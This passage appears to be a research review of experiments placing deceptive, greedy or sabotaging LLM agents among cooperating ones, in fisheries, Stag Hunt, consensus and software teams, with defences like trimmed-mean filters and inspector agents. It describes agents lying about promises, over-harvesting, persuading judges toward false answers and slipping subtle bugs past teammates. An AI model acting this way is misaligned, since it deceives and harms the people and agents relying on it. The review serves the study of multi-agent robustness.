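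The plans do produce the intended behaviour, which human annotators recognised in 29 of 30 fishing runs. The scoring is less convincing, because the winning greedy plan received full marks for being hard to detect even though its first message was "Going all in from the start. Maximum extraction mode."

The researchers removed the steps one at a time to see which mattered, using GPT-4.1-mini agents in the fishery. They measured damage by "system health", an average of survival time, survival rate, gain, equality and restraint. System health was 100% without an adversary. It fell to 51.1% when the adversary followed a single unfiltered plan, 27.0% when it chose the best of several plans, 23.0% when the verifier was added, and 16.1% with the full pipeline. A group that withstands a quickly written hostile prompt may therefore still fail against an adversary that plans.

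The order of these results is more trustworthy than their size. The paper reports a health score of 23.2 for GPT-5-mini with an adversary present, but applying the published formula to the separate measures, with 12 rounds and 120 units as the maxima, gives about 56. Also, unlike the cooperative resilience score from the orchard studies, system health isn't measured against a reference run, so a low score can mean that the population would do poorly even without an adversary.

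### How much of the collapse did the adversary cause?

Kulshreshtha and colleagues report that cooperative groups survived all twelve rounds without overuse, while any of the six behaviours could cause collapse within one to seven rounds. Their results by model, averaged over the six behaviours, are less uniform.

| Model | Rounds survived, no adversary | Rounds survived, one adversary | Change | Gain per agent, no adversary | Gain per agent, one adversary |
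|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | −50% | 120.0 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | −57% | 120.0 | 47.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | −65% | 58.0 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | −75% | 51.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | −31% | 62.3 | 20.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Without an adversary, only the two GPT models were perfectly stable, and GPT-4.1-mini only in the fishery. Its health score was 96.1% in the pasture and 89.9% in the pollution version. Mistral-7B emptied the resource in the first round with or without an adversary, so its results can't be used to judge robustness. Mistral-Large lost the second-smallest share of its survival time, after Mistral-7B, but partly because its survival time was already short without an adversary. Survival time fell by 50–83% across models according to the paper's text, but by 0–75% according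 to its table.

Later models don't all sustain the resource without an adversary either. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a GovSim fishery where each of five agents also needed 7 units a round to stay in the game. With plenty of fish and no planted adversary, the stock lasted all twelve rounds in 72.5% of runs, but it lasted without any agent starving in only 52.5%.

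For the GPT models, the damage is clearly the adversary's doing, and the arithmetic of the lake example explains most of it. Suppose three agents keep an agreement to take 10 units each while the fourth takes 25. The total is 55, just above the 50 that a full lake can replace. The lake starts the second round at 90 units, the third at 70 and the fourth at 30, and in the fourth it is empty. (The paper illustrates the same catches with a lake that lasts until round 7, but that doesn't follow from GovSim's doubling rule.)

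An adversary makes one harvest in four, so on its own it can raise over-usage, the share of harvests above the sustainable level, to at most 25%. Over-usage was 17.4% in the GPT-5-mini groups, which the adversary could have produced alone. But it was 34.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, and for Llama-3.1-405B it rose from 8.3% without an adversary to 62.9% with one, so many of the ordinary agents' harvests in those groups must also have been too large. These agents may have copied the adversary. They may equally have kept taking the agreed amount as the fish stock fell, until that amount was more than the remaining fish could replace. Round-by-round catches for each ordinary agent would show which happened.

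### Fast defectors and quiet ones

Among GPT-4.1-mini agents in the fishery, first-mover advantage and greedy exploitation destroyed the stock fastest. Threat came next, then panic buying and strategic deception. Punishment was the slowest.

The strategies that emptied the lake fastest also worked poorly for the adversary. The winning greedy plan called for 25 units a round and forecast a total of 145, more than the 120 available from twelve rounds of cooperation. If the other three agents hold to 10 units each, the greedy agent gets about 89 before the lake is gone. It does better than a cooperator only if the others cut back. The Threat strategy tries to make them do so. Its instructions also called for 25 units a round, and its runs lasted longer than the greedy ones. That would fit with some agents cutting back under pressure, but the results don't separate the adversary's catch from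 the others'.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues gave a model the transcript and asked it to name the uncooperative agent, using one prompt written for this task and another adapted from a psychological checklist. The model easily identified agents that used threats or greedy exploitation, but with both prompts it mostly missed the quieter strategies of deception and panic buying. This is a weak test of what a group could detect, because both prompts asked only for a name, with no explanation. GovSim also reveals every catch, so anyone who compares an agent's promise of 10 with its catch of 25 can expose the lie after one round.

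### Is punishment uncooperative?

Punishment is the least clear case of defection among the six behaviours, because the agent cooperates until somebody else breaks a rule. Game theorists call a permanent switch to defection after one violation a grim trigger. This threat can keep selfish players to an agreement, and if nobody breaks the agreement, the punisher never does any harm.

The sample plan in Kulshreshtha and colleagues' paper is much harsher than it needs to be. It sets the limit at 8 units, so an agent taking the usual fair share of 10 would already violate it. After one violation, the punisher takes 40 units every round for the rest of the run. If the other three take 10 each, a full lake is empty in two rounds, and the agents that obeyed the limit lose as much as the one that broke it. The plan forecasts 282 units for the punisher, as if the lake could never run out. This behaviour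 is uncooperative because the limit is tight and the punishment is permanent and not aimed at the offender, rather than because it punishes at all.

Counting punishment among the six behaviours also makes the averages in the table harder to interpret. If nobody provoked the punisher, all of its runs would survive, which would bring the average survival rate over the six behaviours to 17% even if no other runs survived. GPT-5-mini's reported rate was 20%, so nearly all of its surviving runs may have been ones in which the "adversary" had no reason to defect.

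### Agents that can pay to punish

Economists usually study a more targeted kind of punishment, in which one player gives up a little of their own payoff to reduce a chosen player's payoff by more. They often use a public-goods game, where players contribute to a pot that grows and is then split equally among everyone, including those who gave nothing. Human players contribute far more once they can punish free-riders.

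In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave LLM agents, seven at a time, the option of sanctioning one another. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could contribute to a shared pot, which was multiplied by 1.6. Agents could join a group without sanctions or one with them, where an agent could spend a token to add 1 to another agent's payoff or subtract 3 from it. If all seven joined the same group, a contributor got back only 0.23 of each token it gave, so an agent that contributed nothing gained about 15 tokens over one that gave everything. In the group with sanctions, the other six could wipe out that gain by spending one token each on punishment.

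The models seldom chose to punish. They punished between 0 and 0.88 times for every reward, compared with 1.66 times for people in the original human experiment. Llama-3.3-70B agents nevertheless contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people did. By contrast, o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed 5.4 tokens and chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time. These models are old, but *CoopEval*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reports that recent models still defect consistently in one-off social dilemmas, whether or not they reason first.

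We can learn little about persistent defectors from high contributions among agents that mostly reward one another. None of these groups contained a persistent defector, and the simulation changed the agents' identifiers every round, so they could not have recognised a repeat offender. Agents that can remember one another can use a gentler form of exclusion. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), agents shared gossip and chose reputable partners, which kept cooperation from collapsing.

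Other experiments give more reason to doubt that LLM agents can police themselves by punishing one another:

- In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish lowered final-round contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, where in people it raises them by about twelve. The agents punished the wrong target, often singling out the most conspicuous contributor before anyone had done anything to retaliate against.
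- In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about rules for their own society in 30 runs and never once proposed that individuals should pay to punish each other. They preferred penalties that an overseer or the simulation would administer.
- Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, found that one agent in a simulated town received 54 of 57 sanctions and carried on offending.

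A shared rule may do more to sustain cooperation than the power to punish. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated a fishery in which agents could punish one another, imitate successful neighbours and vote on a common norm. Groups of LLM agents that could vote but not imitate lasted 27.1 rounds on average, against 16.2 for groups that could do neither. The study's evidence that punishment sustains cooperation comes only from simple programmed agents, whose cooperation broke down faster when the experimenters switched punishment off at round 15.

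### Returning the catch or expelling the offender

*Restitution Over Deterrence*, also from ICML 2026, is the most direct test of enforcement against a planted defector. A single greedy outsider emptied the fishery within two or three rounds, and social pressure did not stop it. The experimenters then let the agents vote on sanctions, and a majority vote returned the outsider's catch to the lake. This brought a 2.7- to 4.3-fold improvement across four model families, with eight runs per condition.

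Ejecting the outsider worked less well, and so did returning the fish after a delay. GovSim's doubling rule may explain why. Suppose four agents take 10 units each from a full lake of 100 and an outsider takes the remaining 60. If the outsider is expelled, the lake is still empty. If its 60 units are put back before the stock doubles, the lake refills to 100. Restitution repairs the damage and removes the profit, and it works even on an adversary that fines would not deter.

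Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone, but this works only on an outsider that responds to what the others say.

Agents may also be unwilling to vote for enforcement. In Rehm's fishery, agents could write laws as short computer programs, preview their effects and pass them by majority. When fish were plentiful, the ability to make laws raised the share of runs without starvation from 52.5% to 75.0%, although the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When fish were too scarce to feed everyone, it made almost no difference. Agents often proposed exiling members, but only 1.6% of those bills passed when the preview named the agent to be exiled. In a controlled replay of one such law, 8% of voters approved it when the preview named the victim, compared with 55% when the removal would happen only in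 a later round.

Rehm's agents were deciding whether to expel innocent colleagues to save food, and one result suggests that they might treat a cheat differently. Telling voters that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning lowered support for removing a peer by 28 percentage points, a larger drop than when they were told that the peer would die. The bill they were voting on met none of those conditions. In GovSim, the public record of catches would provide evidence of a persistent over-harvester's violation after a single round, so the group would only have to add the warning. Meeting all three conditions would still take time, and the group would have little, because one outsider can empty the lake in two or three rounds.

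## Players that promise to cooperate and then defect: Stag Hunt and consensus

Three fishers can keep a lake alive beside a greedy fourth if they cut back far enough. Some joint tasks leave no such room, because they fail unless everybody takes part. Game theorists model them with the Stag Hunt, the game in which the Mixtral agent described earlier gave up on its group and hunted hare. Each of four players secretly chooses what to hunt:

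| Choice | Points if all the others hunt stag | Points if anyone else hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 10 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

In Stag Hunt, an agent that expects the others to hunt stag does best by joining them, so the game is not a social dilemma. Agents fail to cooperate because they doubt that the others will. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the chance that all three others will do so is above 30%. If they decide independently, each must be more than about 67% likely to hunt stag, since 0.67³ is about 0.3.

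Non-binding promises, or cheap talk, can remove that doubt. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, let each agent broadcast a single word before the hunt. In groups of four different models, cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7%. The promises are believable because a hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by falsely promising stag. In a public-goods game where liars profit, because the giver gets back only 0.4 of each contributed token, talk raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average earnings from 184 tokens to 128. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

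An agent that promises stag and hunts hare therefore gives up 7 points whenever the others would have kept their word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies a broken promise as "sabotaging" if it leaves both the agent and the group no better off, and "selfish" if the agent gains at the group's expense. The study assigned public promises to nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six one-shot games and let them act in private. The models broke 56.6% of the promises, mostly for their own gain. This may reveal little about how models treat promises they choose to make, but ordinary models evidently break promises when they benefit from doing so. In the Stag Hunt they don't benefit, so a player that always lies there represents a saboteur or a malfunction rather than a selfish agent.

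### What one liar destroys

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou put such liars, which they called Byzantine agents, among four models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Each condition had 20 trials of five rounds. The experimenters picked the liars at random for each trial, and all agents could see every earlier message, choice and payoff. In one condition, the liar always promised stag but hunted hare only half the time.

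| | Ordinary agents hunting stag, rounds 1 to 5 (%) | Rounds in which all four hunted stag | Average points per ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98, 91, 86, 86, 85 | 77% | 8.0 |
| One liar | 98, 43, 43, 27, 38 | 0% | 1.5 |
| Two liars | 100, 23, 30, 30, 33 | 0% | 1.7 |
| One part-time liar | 97, 62, 50, 48, 48 | 12% | 2.4 |

The two zeros follow from the rules of the game, so they are not findings. The experiment measures how the ordinary agents respond, and the payoffs are more informative about this than the cooperation rates.

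When one player always lies, an ordinary agent does best by hunting hare for 3 points. Agents can't identify the liar before the first hunt, so one that trusted it once and then switched to hare would average 2.4 points a round. The actual average was 1.5. Of the 6.5 points each agent lost per round, about 5.6 were unavoidable with a liar present, and agents lost the other 0.9 by continuing to hunt a stag they could not catch. More cooperation meant lower earnings, which is why groups with two liars did slightly better than groups with one. A benchmark that measured only how often agents cooperated would rank these groups in the wrong order.

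### Switching and persisting

El Mir and colleagues called a model defection-prone if it switched to hare for the rest of the game after the first betrayal in more than half of its trials, and cooperation-persistent otherwise. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched in all 32 of their trials, Qwen in 2 of 15, and Llama in 3 of 13. The defection-prone models averaged 2.42 points a round, almost exactly what a player loses by wrongly trusting a partner once, while the persistent ones averaged 0.45.

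In games with one liar, 28 of the 60 ordinary players (47%) were persistent models, close to the 43% who hunted stag in round 2. The paper's headline finding that about half of the agents keep cooperating after betrayal therefore largely reflects which models the experimenters chose. A group of four Mixtral agents would presumably have stopped cooperating almost at once.

The decision to keep hunting stag doesn't seem to come from calculation. After four failed hunts, one Qwen agent noted that another player had hunted hare every time. But it gave more weight to the latest friendly messages, which it read as possible signs of "a growing trust among the players", and hunted stag again.

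A model's type can differ from one set of trials to another. In groups of four, El Mir and colleagues classed GPT-4o as defection-prone in all 27 of its trials, including 12 in which it hunted hare from the start, before anyone had lied. In groups of five and six, it switched permanently in 10 of 27 trials, so they classed it as cooperation-persistent. The cause of the change is unclear, because the larger groups also contained different models and the two tables may count early defectors differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also switched less often in the larger groups, in 8 of 14 trials compared with 17 of 17 in groups of four.

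El Mir and colleagues suggest that persistent models suffer an "alignment tax", meaning that training to be cooperative may make them exploitable. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of training from that of model size or other differences between the families. The points that persistent models lose also don't go to a constant liar, which earns 3 points whether or not its victims persist.

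### A liar that keeps half its promises

Part-time lying did less damage than constant lying, but more of the damage was avoidable. If the three ordinary agents had hunted stag in every round, they would have caught it half the time and averaged 5 points a round, compared with 3 for hunting hare. They averaged 2.4, which was 2.6 less than they could have earned. Under constant lying, the shortfall was 0.9.

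Still, giving up was reasonable for each agent individually. Since the liar defects half the time, hunting stag beats hare only if both other ordinary agents are at least 60% likely to join in. The whole group's 12% success rate implies that all three ordinary agents hunted stag in only about a quarter of rounds. Agents should give up on stag if a liar always defects, but if it defects only some of the time, they do better to keep hunting it together, which they can manage only if they trust one another more than they trust the liar.

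The part-time liar earned 2.64 points a round, 11% more than the ordinary agents but less than the 3 it would have earned by always hunting hare. The paper interprets its lead over the ordinary agents as the adversary capturing the gains from cooperation, but the adversary also harmed itself, though less than it harmed the others.

### Telling agents that they cannot see everyone

Cooperation also collapsed in some groups with no liar when El Mir and colleagues restricted who could see whose messages. In a ring, each agent sees only its two neighbours' messages. In a star, one central agent sees every message and the others see only the central agent's. Only some groups knew about the restriction. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag.

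| Messages visible | Agents told | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

An agent in a ring does not see one of the three messages, but this evidently did no harm until the prompt mentioned the missing message. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that agents then start to worry about what the players they can't see intend.

But the prompts also differed in other ways. The agents that were told had to consider what unseen players might have said and answer the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", which encourages doubt. For the agents that were not told, the experimenters removed the number of players from the prompt and hid the unseen players' past actions, so these agents had no sign that anyone was missing.

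The top row shows how much wording matters, because nothing was hidden from either group there. The game without a liar in the earlier table is an even closer comparison. Its prompt apparently matches the "not told" prompt with all messages visible, except that it gives the number of players, yet its groups succeeded in 77% of rounds instead of 100%. The results show that cooperation among these models depends heavily on the prompt, but they don't isolate the effect of knowing about a restriction. That would require changing only the sentence about the restriction.

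With a liar in the star, ordinary agents cooperated 13% of the time when the liar was at the centre and 28% when it was at the edge. The paper describes the dangers of the star and the liar as multiplying each other. But agents who knew they were in a star cooperated only 24% of the time without a liar, so a liar at the edge added no visible harm.

### The Byzantine generals

The theory of groups with lying members is much older than language models. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved the central result in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) and retold it as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). Generals camped around a city must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, but some of them are traitors. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, who may tell each other what they received. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the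 commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

If messages are unsigned, so that anyone can misreport what they heard, a group can guarantee this against *f* traitors only if it has at least 3*f* + 1 members. Three generals therefore cannot guarantee it against even one traitor. Suppose lieutenant A hears "attack" from the commander, but lieutenant B reports having heard "retreat". Either B is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and A cannot tell which. If B is lying, the commander is loyal and A must attack. A must also attack if the commander gave two orders, because A cannot tell the two cases apart. But in that second case, B has heard "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from A. By the same reasoning B must retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

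Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes on the order it received, then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and only one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three versions and reach the same conclusion. Passing on the orders raises the total number of messages to 9 for four generals with one traitor and 156 for seven with two. Unforgeable signatures remove the limit on traitors, because the lieutenants can show one another the commander's contradictory orders.

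The Stag Hunt satisfies the bound, since four members are enough to tolerate one liar. But the theorem guarantees only that the honest members can reach a common decision. If the liar won't hunt stag, the best common decision for the other three is to hunt hare. The problem the theorem addresses also doesn't arise in the game with open messages, because the liar sends everyone the same message and the game publishes every choice, so the honest agents all have the same evidence from the second round. The bound becomes relevant only when the honest members can succeed without the liar. In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), for example, a run succeeds when the three ordinary agents hold the same position, whatever the hostile insider's position is.

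A sparse network may be unable to guarantee agreement even if it has enough members. According to *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), the number of liars, *f*, must also be less than half the smallest number of members whose removal would split the network. Removing two members splits a ring of four, and removing the centre splits a star, so neither could guarantee agreement with even one liar.

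### Can language models agree on a number?

Several recent experiments give LLM agents a task to which the bound does apply. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents try to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer it. A run ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement was valid if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

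Even with no liar present, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement (67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with the smaller Qwen3-8B). Groups of 16 did worse than groups of 4. Mentioning that liars might exist lowered Qwen3-14B's success from 75.4% to 59.1% and doubled the time it took. Telling Stag Hunt players about hidden messages had a similar effect.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Success fell further, mostly because runs timed out. The liars rarely caused a false agreement.

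Part of this stalling comes from the voting rule. If the liars never vote to stop, a group with one liar needs stop votes from six of its eight honest agents. With two liars it needs seven, and with three or four it needs all eight. The honest agents' instructions were also inconsistent, requiring "ALL agents" to propose the same number in one place and only the honest ones in another. An agent that took the first requirement literally would wait for the liar to propose the same number, as in a Stag Hunt.

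These liars were weaker than the traitors in the theory because they had to send everyone the same message. All agents therefore saw the same list of numbers. If the honest agents had all adopted the median of that list, they would have agreed after one round regardless of the number of liars, though possibly on a liar's number. The honest agents had enough information to agree but lacked a shared rule for using it.

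Anand and Pappas supplied part of such a rule. They ran fifteen honest agents on a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, alongside liars that pushed towards the two ends of the range. Under the classical bound, fifteen honest agents can tolerate up to seven liars. Without filtering, the honest agents agreed in only 1 of 10 runs with two liars and 3 of 10 with four. Anand and Pappas then removed the *f* highest and *f* lowest numbers before each agent saw the list. If honest agents propose 20, 22, 23 and 25 and a liar proposes 50, the average is 28, but without the highest and lowest numbers it is about 23. With this filter, agreement rose to about 100%.

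The filter also raised success from 60% to 100% when there were no liars and *f* was 6. That setting leaves at most three of fifteen numbers to choose from, so some of the improvement comes from simplifying the task rather than blocking lies. Success continued beyond the theoretical limit because these liars always proposed extreme numbers. Anand and Pappas note that a liar could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the honest range.

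### Questions with right answers

Agents may be better protected when a question has a right answer, because they can check what others tell them. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of seven LLM agents often coped with six malicious members, although the classical limit is two.

In the first tests, the malicious members were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo beside GPT-4o-mini, answering ten questions chosen to separate strong models from weak ones. One fully connected group had one strong agent and six "malicious" ones solving maths problems, and 63% of their initial answers were correct. Even if the strong agent was always right, the other six must have been right more than half the time. They were faulty rather than hostile, so the result doesn't contradict the bound, which covers the worst possible liars.

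Zheng and colleagues also proposed a defence in which agents adopt the answers of more confident neighbours. One version asks each agent to state its confidence, which gives a liar an obvious opening. Lee and colleagues tested this method on seven agents, one of them an adversary that always claimed full confidence. On commonsense questions in a fully connected group, average accuracy fell from 69.0% before discussion to 14.3% after it. They then had each agent score its neighbours' answers itself and discard up to three that scored worse than its own. Accuracy was 69.5% both before and after discussion. The defence kept the liar from doing harm, but on average the agents gained nothing from talking to one another. (Zheng and colleagues' other version reads confidence from a model's internal activity, which is harder to fake but requires access to the inside of every agent.)

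Another defence avoids relying on any one member. In systems where a leader proposes each answer, a lying leader can force the group to start again with a new leader. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system in which evaluators score all the answers at once. The system combines their scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which a dishonest minority cannot move far.

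Agents have the most trouble checking each other's claims when none of them has all the evidence. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), agents had to recover a fact by pooling clues. When all of them were honest, a majority reached the truth in 261 of 360 runs. When one agent deceived the others, that fell to 51. About half of the failures ended without consensus, and the rest with a majority for a planted false answer. Liars in the number game mostly caused delay, but this deceiver could also steer the group, because it had a specific falsehood to promote and the others could not verify its clue. The lie may not account for the whole drop, because the deceiver held a key piece of evidence that the group no longer received honestly.

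### Knowing who lies and acting on it

Persistent Stag Hunt players keep cooperating with an agent whose record shows that it always defects. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) found that agents similarly fail to act on what they know in a game that the honest players can win. Five agents negotiate a series of projects, and a deal needs four votes. One agent wants every negotiation to fail and disguises its objections as ordinary bargaining. After each game, the agents score how much they trust one another and carry only those scores into the next.

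The agents identified the saboteur within a few games, but without guidance on how to use their trust scores, they did not reach significantly more deals than agents that kept no scores. Explicit guidance raised the agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points. The same model with the same trust scores could therefore reach more deals under different instructions, which Sarker and colleagues call the trust–agreement gap.

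The voting rule helps explain why identifying the saboteur is not enough. The group can spare only one vote, so if the saboteur always votes no, all four honest parties must accept the deal. Even if they ignore its objections, they still have to settle the real differences among themselves. Pushing for agreement regardless of the terms doesn't solve the problem either. In baseline games, GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached a deal 99.5% of the time, but its rate of invalid deals, in which a party accepted less than its own stated minimum, was 67.8%. With reasoning, it reached a deal slightly less often, 95.5% of the time, and the invalid rate fell to 14.7%.

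## Faulty and persuasive members in working teams

In a team that writes software or answers questions, an adversary does harm through what it contributes, whereas an over-harvester takes from a common stock and a liar in a Stag Hunt withholds its help. The adversary in a team can give its teammates faulty work to build on, or persuade them to abandon their own good work. The other agents all want the same result, so they have no conflict of interest to settle, but they must notice the errors.

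### Two ways to make a worker faulty

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted one faulty agent at a time in six existing multi-agent systems. They first posted the work in 2024 and ran most of the experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the results come from an older generation of models.

The first method, AutoTransform, uses a language model to rewrite an agent's role description. The model lists errors that such an agent could make without its teammates noticing, then writes a new description in which the agent keeps its job but makes those errors. The second method, AutoInject, leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages before the other agents receive them. By default, it puts errors into 20% of the lines in every message. AutoInject gives much better control over the error rate. A GPT-3.5 agent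 rewritten by AutoTransform and told to put syntax errors into 20% of its lines averaged 1.6%.

The teams wrote short programs, solved arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translated ambiguous sentences and judged which of two chatbot answers was better. Each task had a score from 0 to 100. The ordinary agents did not know that a teammate was faulty.

### Chains, flat teams and hierarchies

The six systems fall into three structures. The scores below are averages over both models and both methods.

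| Structure | Systems | No faulty agent | One faulty agent | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: each agent passes its work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 61.4 | 37.7 | 23.7 |
| Flat: agents talk back and forth | Camel, SPP | 60.9 | 50.4 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical: agents discuss, with another agent above them | MAD, AgentVerse | 60.4 | 54.9 | 5.5 |

Huang and colleagues report the drops in score as percentages, but they are percentage points. Linear teams lost 39% of their original score, flat teams 17% and hierarchical teams 9%.

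In Self-collaboration, an analyst instructs a coder, and a tester checks the program. Only one agent writes the code, so the tester has nothing to compare it with. In MAD, two debaters answer the same question and a judge decides between them, so the judge usually sees a sound answer beside the faulty one. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' resilience to this. If they are right, duplicating work matters at least as much as having a hierarchy, and a manager whose workers each did a different part of the job would be much less protected from a faulty one.

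The averages also exaggerate the gap between hierarchical teams and the other two structures. Self-collaboration and SPP only write code, the task that suffered most from errors (a drop of 22.6 points, against 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for judging answers and 4.7 for translation). Code therefore accounts for two of the five results in both the linear and flat averages, but only two of the eight in the hierarchical one. If the four tasks count equally, the GPT-3.5 drops under injected errors are about 14 points for linear teams, 10 for flat and 5 for hierarchical, instead of 17, 14 and 5. On code alone they are 29, 32 and 16, so flat teams did no better than linear ones.

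Hierarchical teams also lost least when Huang and colleagues switched to Llama-3.1-70B, but whether linear or flat teams lost most depended on the method. Linear teams lost 62 points and flat teams 38 with a rewritten role, compared with 35 and 40 with injected errors. In a cleaner comparison, four GPT-3.5 agents solved the arithmetic questions either under one leader or as equals who all saw one another's answers. The led team lost 6 points under one method and 8 under the other, while the team of equals lost 8 and 12. With only 50 questions, the gaps between the two teams amount to one or two answers.

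A hierarchy helps only if the faulty agent is not at the top. In Camel, one agent gives instructions and the other carries them out. The code score was 25.3 when the instructing agent was faulty and 29.3 when the agent following instructions was faulty. In AgentVerse, a team with a faulty solver scored 16 points in arithmetic. Adding a faulty critic lowered the score to 14, but adding a faulty planner lowered it to 2. An honest judge can also be misled. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), one agent defended a true answer, another defended a false one, and a third copy of the same model judged between them. Even small models argued well enough to make the judge choose the false answer, often with high confidence.

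### Errors that teammates notice

Teams coped better with obvious errors than with subtle ones. Code that ran but did the wrong thing cut the average programming score of the GPT-3.5 teams from 64.7 to 39.2, while syntax errors cut it to 47.8. Self-collaboration runs its programs through a compiler. Its score fell only from 76.2 to 75.6 with syntax errors, but to 40.9 with the subtler errors. An automatic check can therefore protect even a linear team, but only against the errors it tests for.

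Spreading errors across more messages did more harm than adding errors to the messages already affected. When Huang and colleagues put errors in 20% of the lines in 20% of messages, the average score was 60.6. Raising the share of affected messages to 60% lowered it to 47.5, while raising the share of bad lines to 60% lowered it only to 53.8. A message full of mistakes prompts teammates to ask for a correction.

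Such corrections sometimes left a team better off than before. In one Camel run, the injected bug sat below a bug the agent had made itself. Its partner noticed only the injected one, but the rewrite fixed both. MAD's score for judging chatbot answers rose by up to 12.1% with injected errors. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the errors giving debaters that had been repeating themselves something new to discuss.

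The agents trusted descriptions of code more than the code itself. A comment that a bug had been fixed could lead all six systems to accept a program that still contained it.

### The Challenger and the Inspector

Huang and colleagues tried two safeguards. The Challenger adds text to every agent's role description that allows the agent to dispute the work it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts, checks and corrects every message. The table gives programming scores for Self-collaboration with GPT-3.5.

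| | No safeguard | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten role | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Injected errors | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The rewritten role lowered the team's performance by 32.9 points, and the two safeguards together restored 31.7 of those points, or 96.4%. This figure is the share of lost performance recovered in one system under one method, although the paper's abstract describes it as errors recovered. Under injected errors, the share was 93%.

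The Challenger works because all the agents run on the same model. The tester was already able to find the coder's mistakes, but its role confined it to its own job. The Inspector requires more trust, since a faulty one could alter every message in the team. It also adds a check to each message, which has its own drawbacks.

### One bad vote in five

A faulty coder makes mistakes but doesn't defend them. In many other experiments, an adversary argues for a wrong answer, and a simple vote shows how much difference the arguing can make.

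Suppose five agents answer yes-or-no questions independently, each is right 80% of the time, and the majority decides. The team is right when at least three agents are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942.

Now replace one agent with a saboteur that always votes for the wrong answer. At least three of the other four must be right:

4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ = 0.819.

The saboteur's vote lowers the team's accuracy by 12 percentage points. This removes nearly all the benefit of voting, since a single honest agent is right 80% of the time. But the damage goes no further, and extra members can repair it. A team of nine with one saboteur is right 94.4% of the time, about as often as a team of five honest agents.

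If the agents talk before they vote, the saboteur can also change the other four votes.

| Team of five | Accuracy of each honest agent | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| No saboteur | 80% | 94.2% |
| Saboteur votes but doesn't persuade | 80% | 81.9% |
| Saboteur persuades a little | 70% | 65.2% |
| Saboteur persuades more | 60% | 47.5% |

Making each honest agent 10 points less accurate lowers the team's accuracy by 17 points, more than the lost vote did. The table is still based on the assumption that honest agents make their mistakes independently, which gives a majority its advantage over a single agent. Agents that hear the same argument may all be misled by it on the same questions. If the argument convinces every honest agent on 30% of questions and nobody on the rest, the team of five is right 57% of the time, and adding members cannot raise that above 70%.

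### Adversaries that argue

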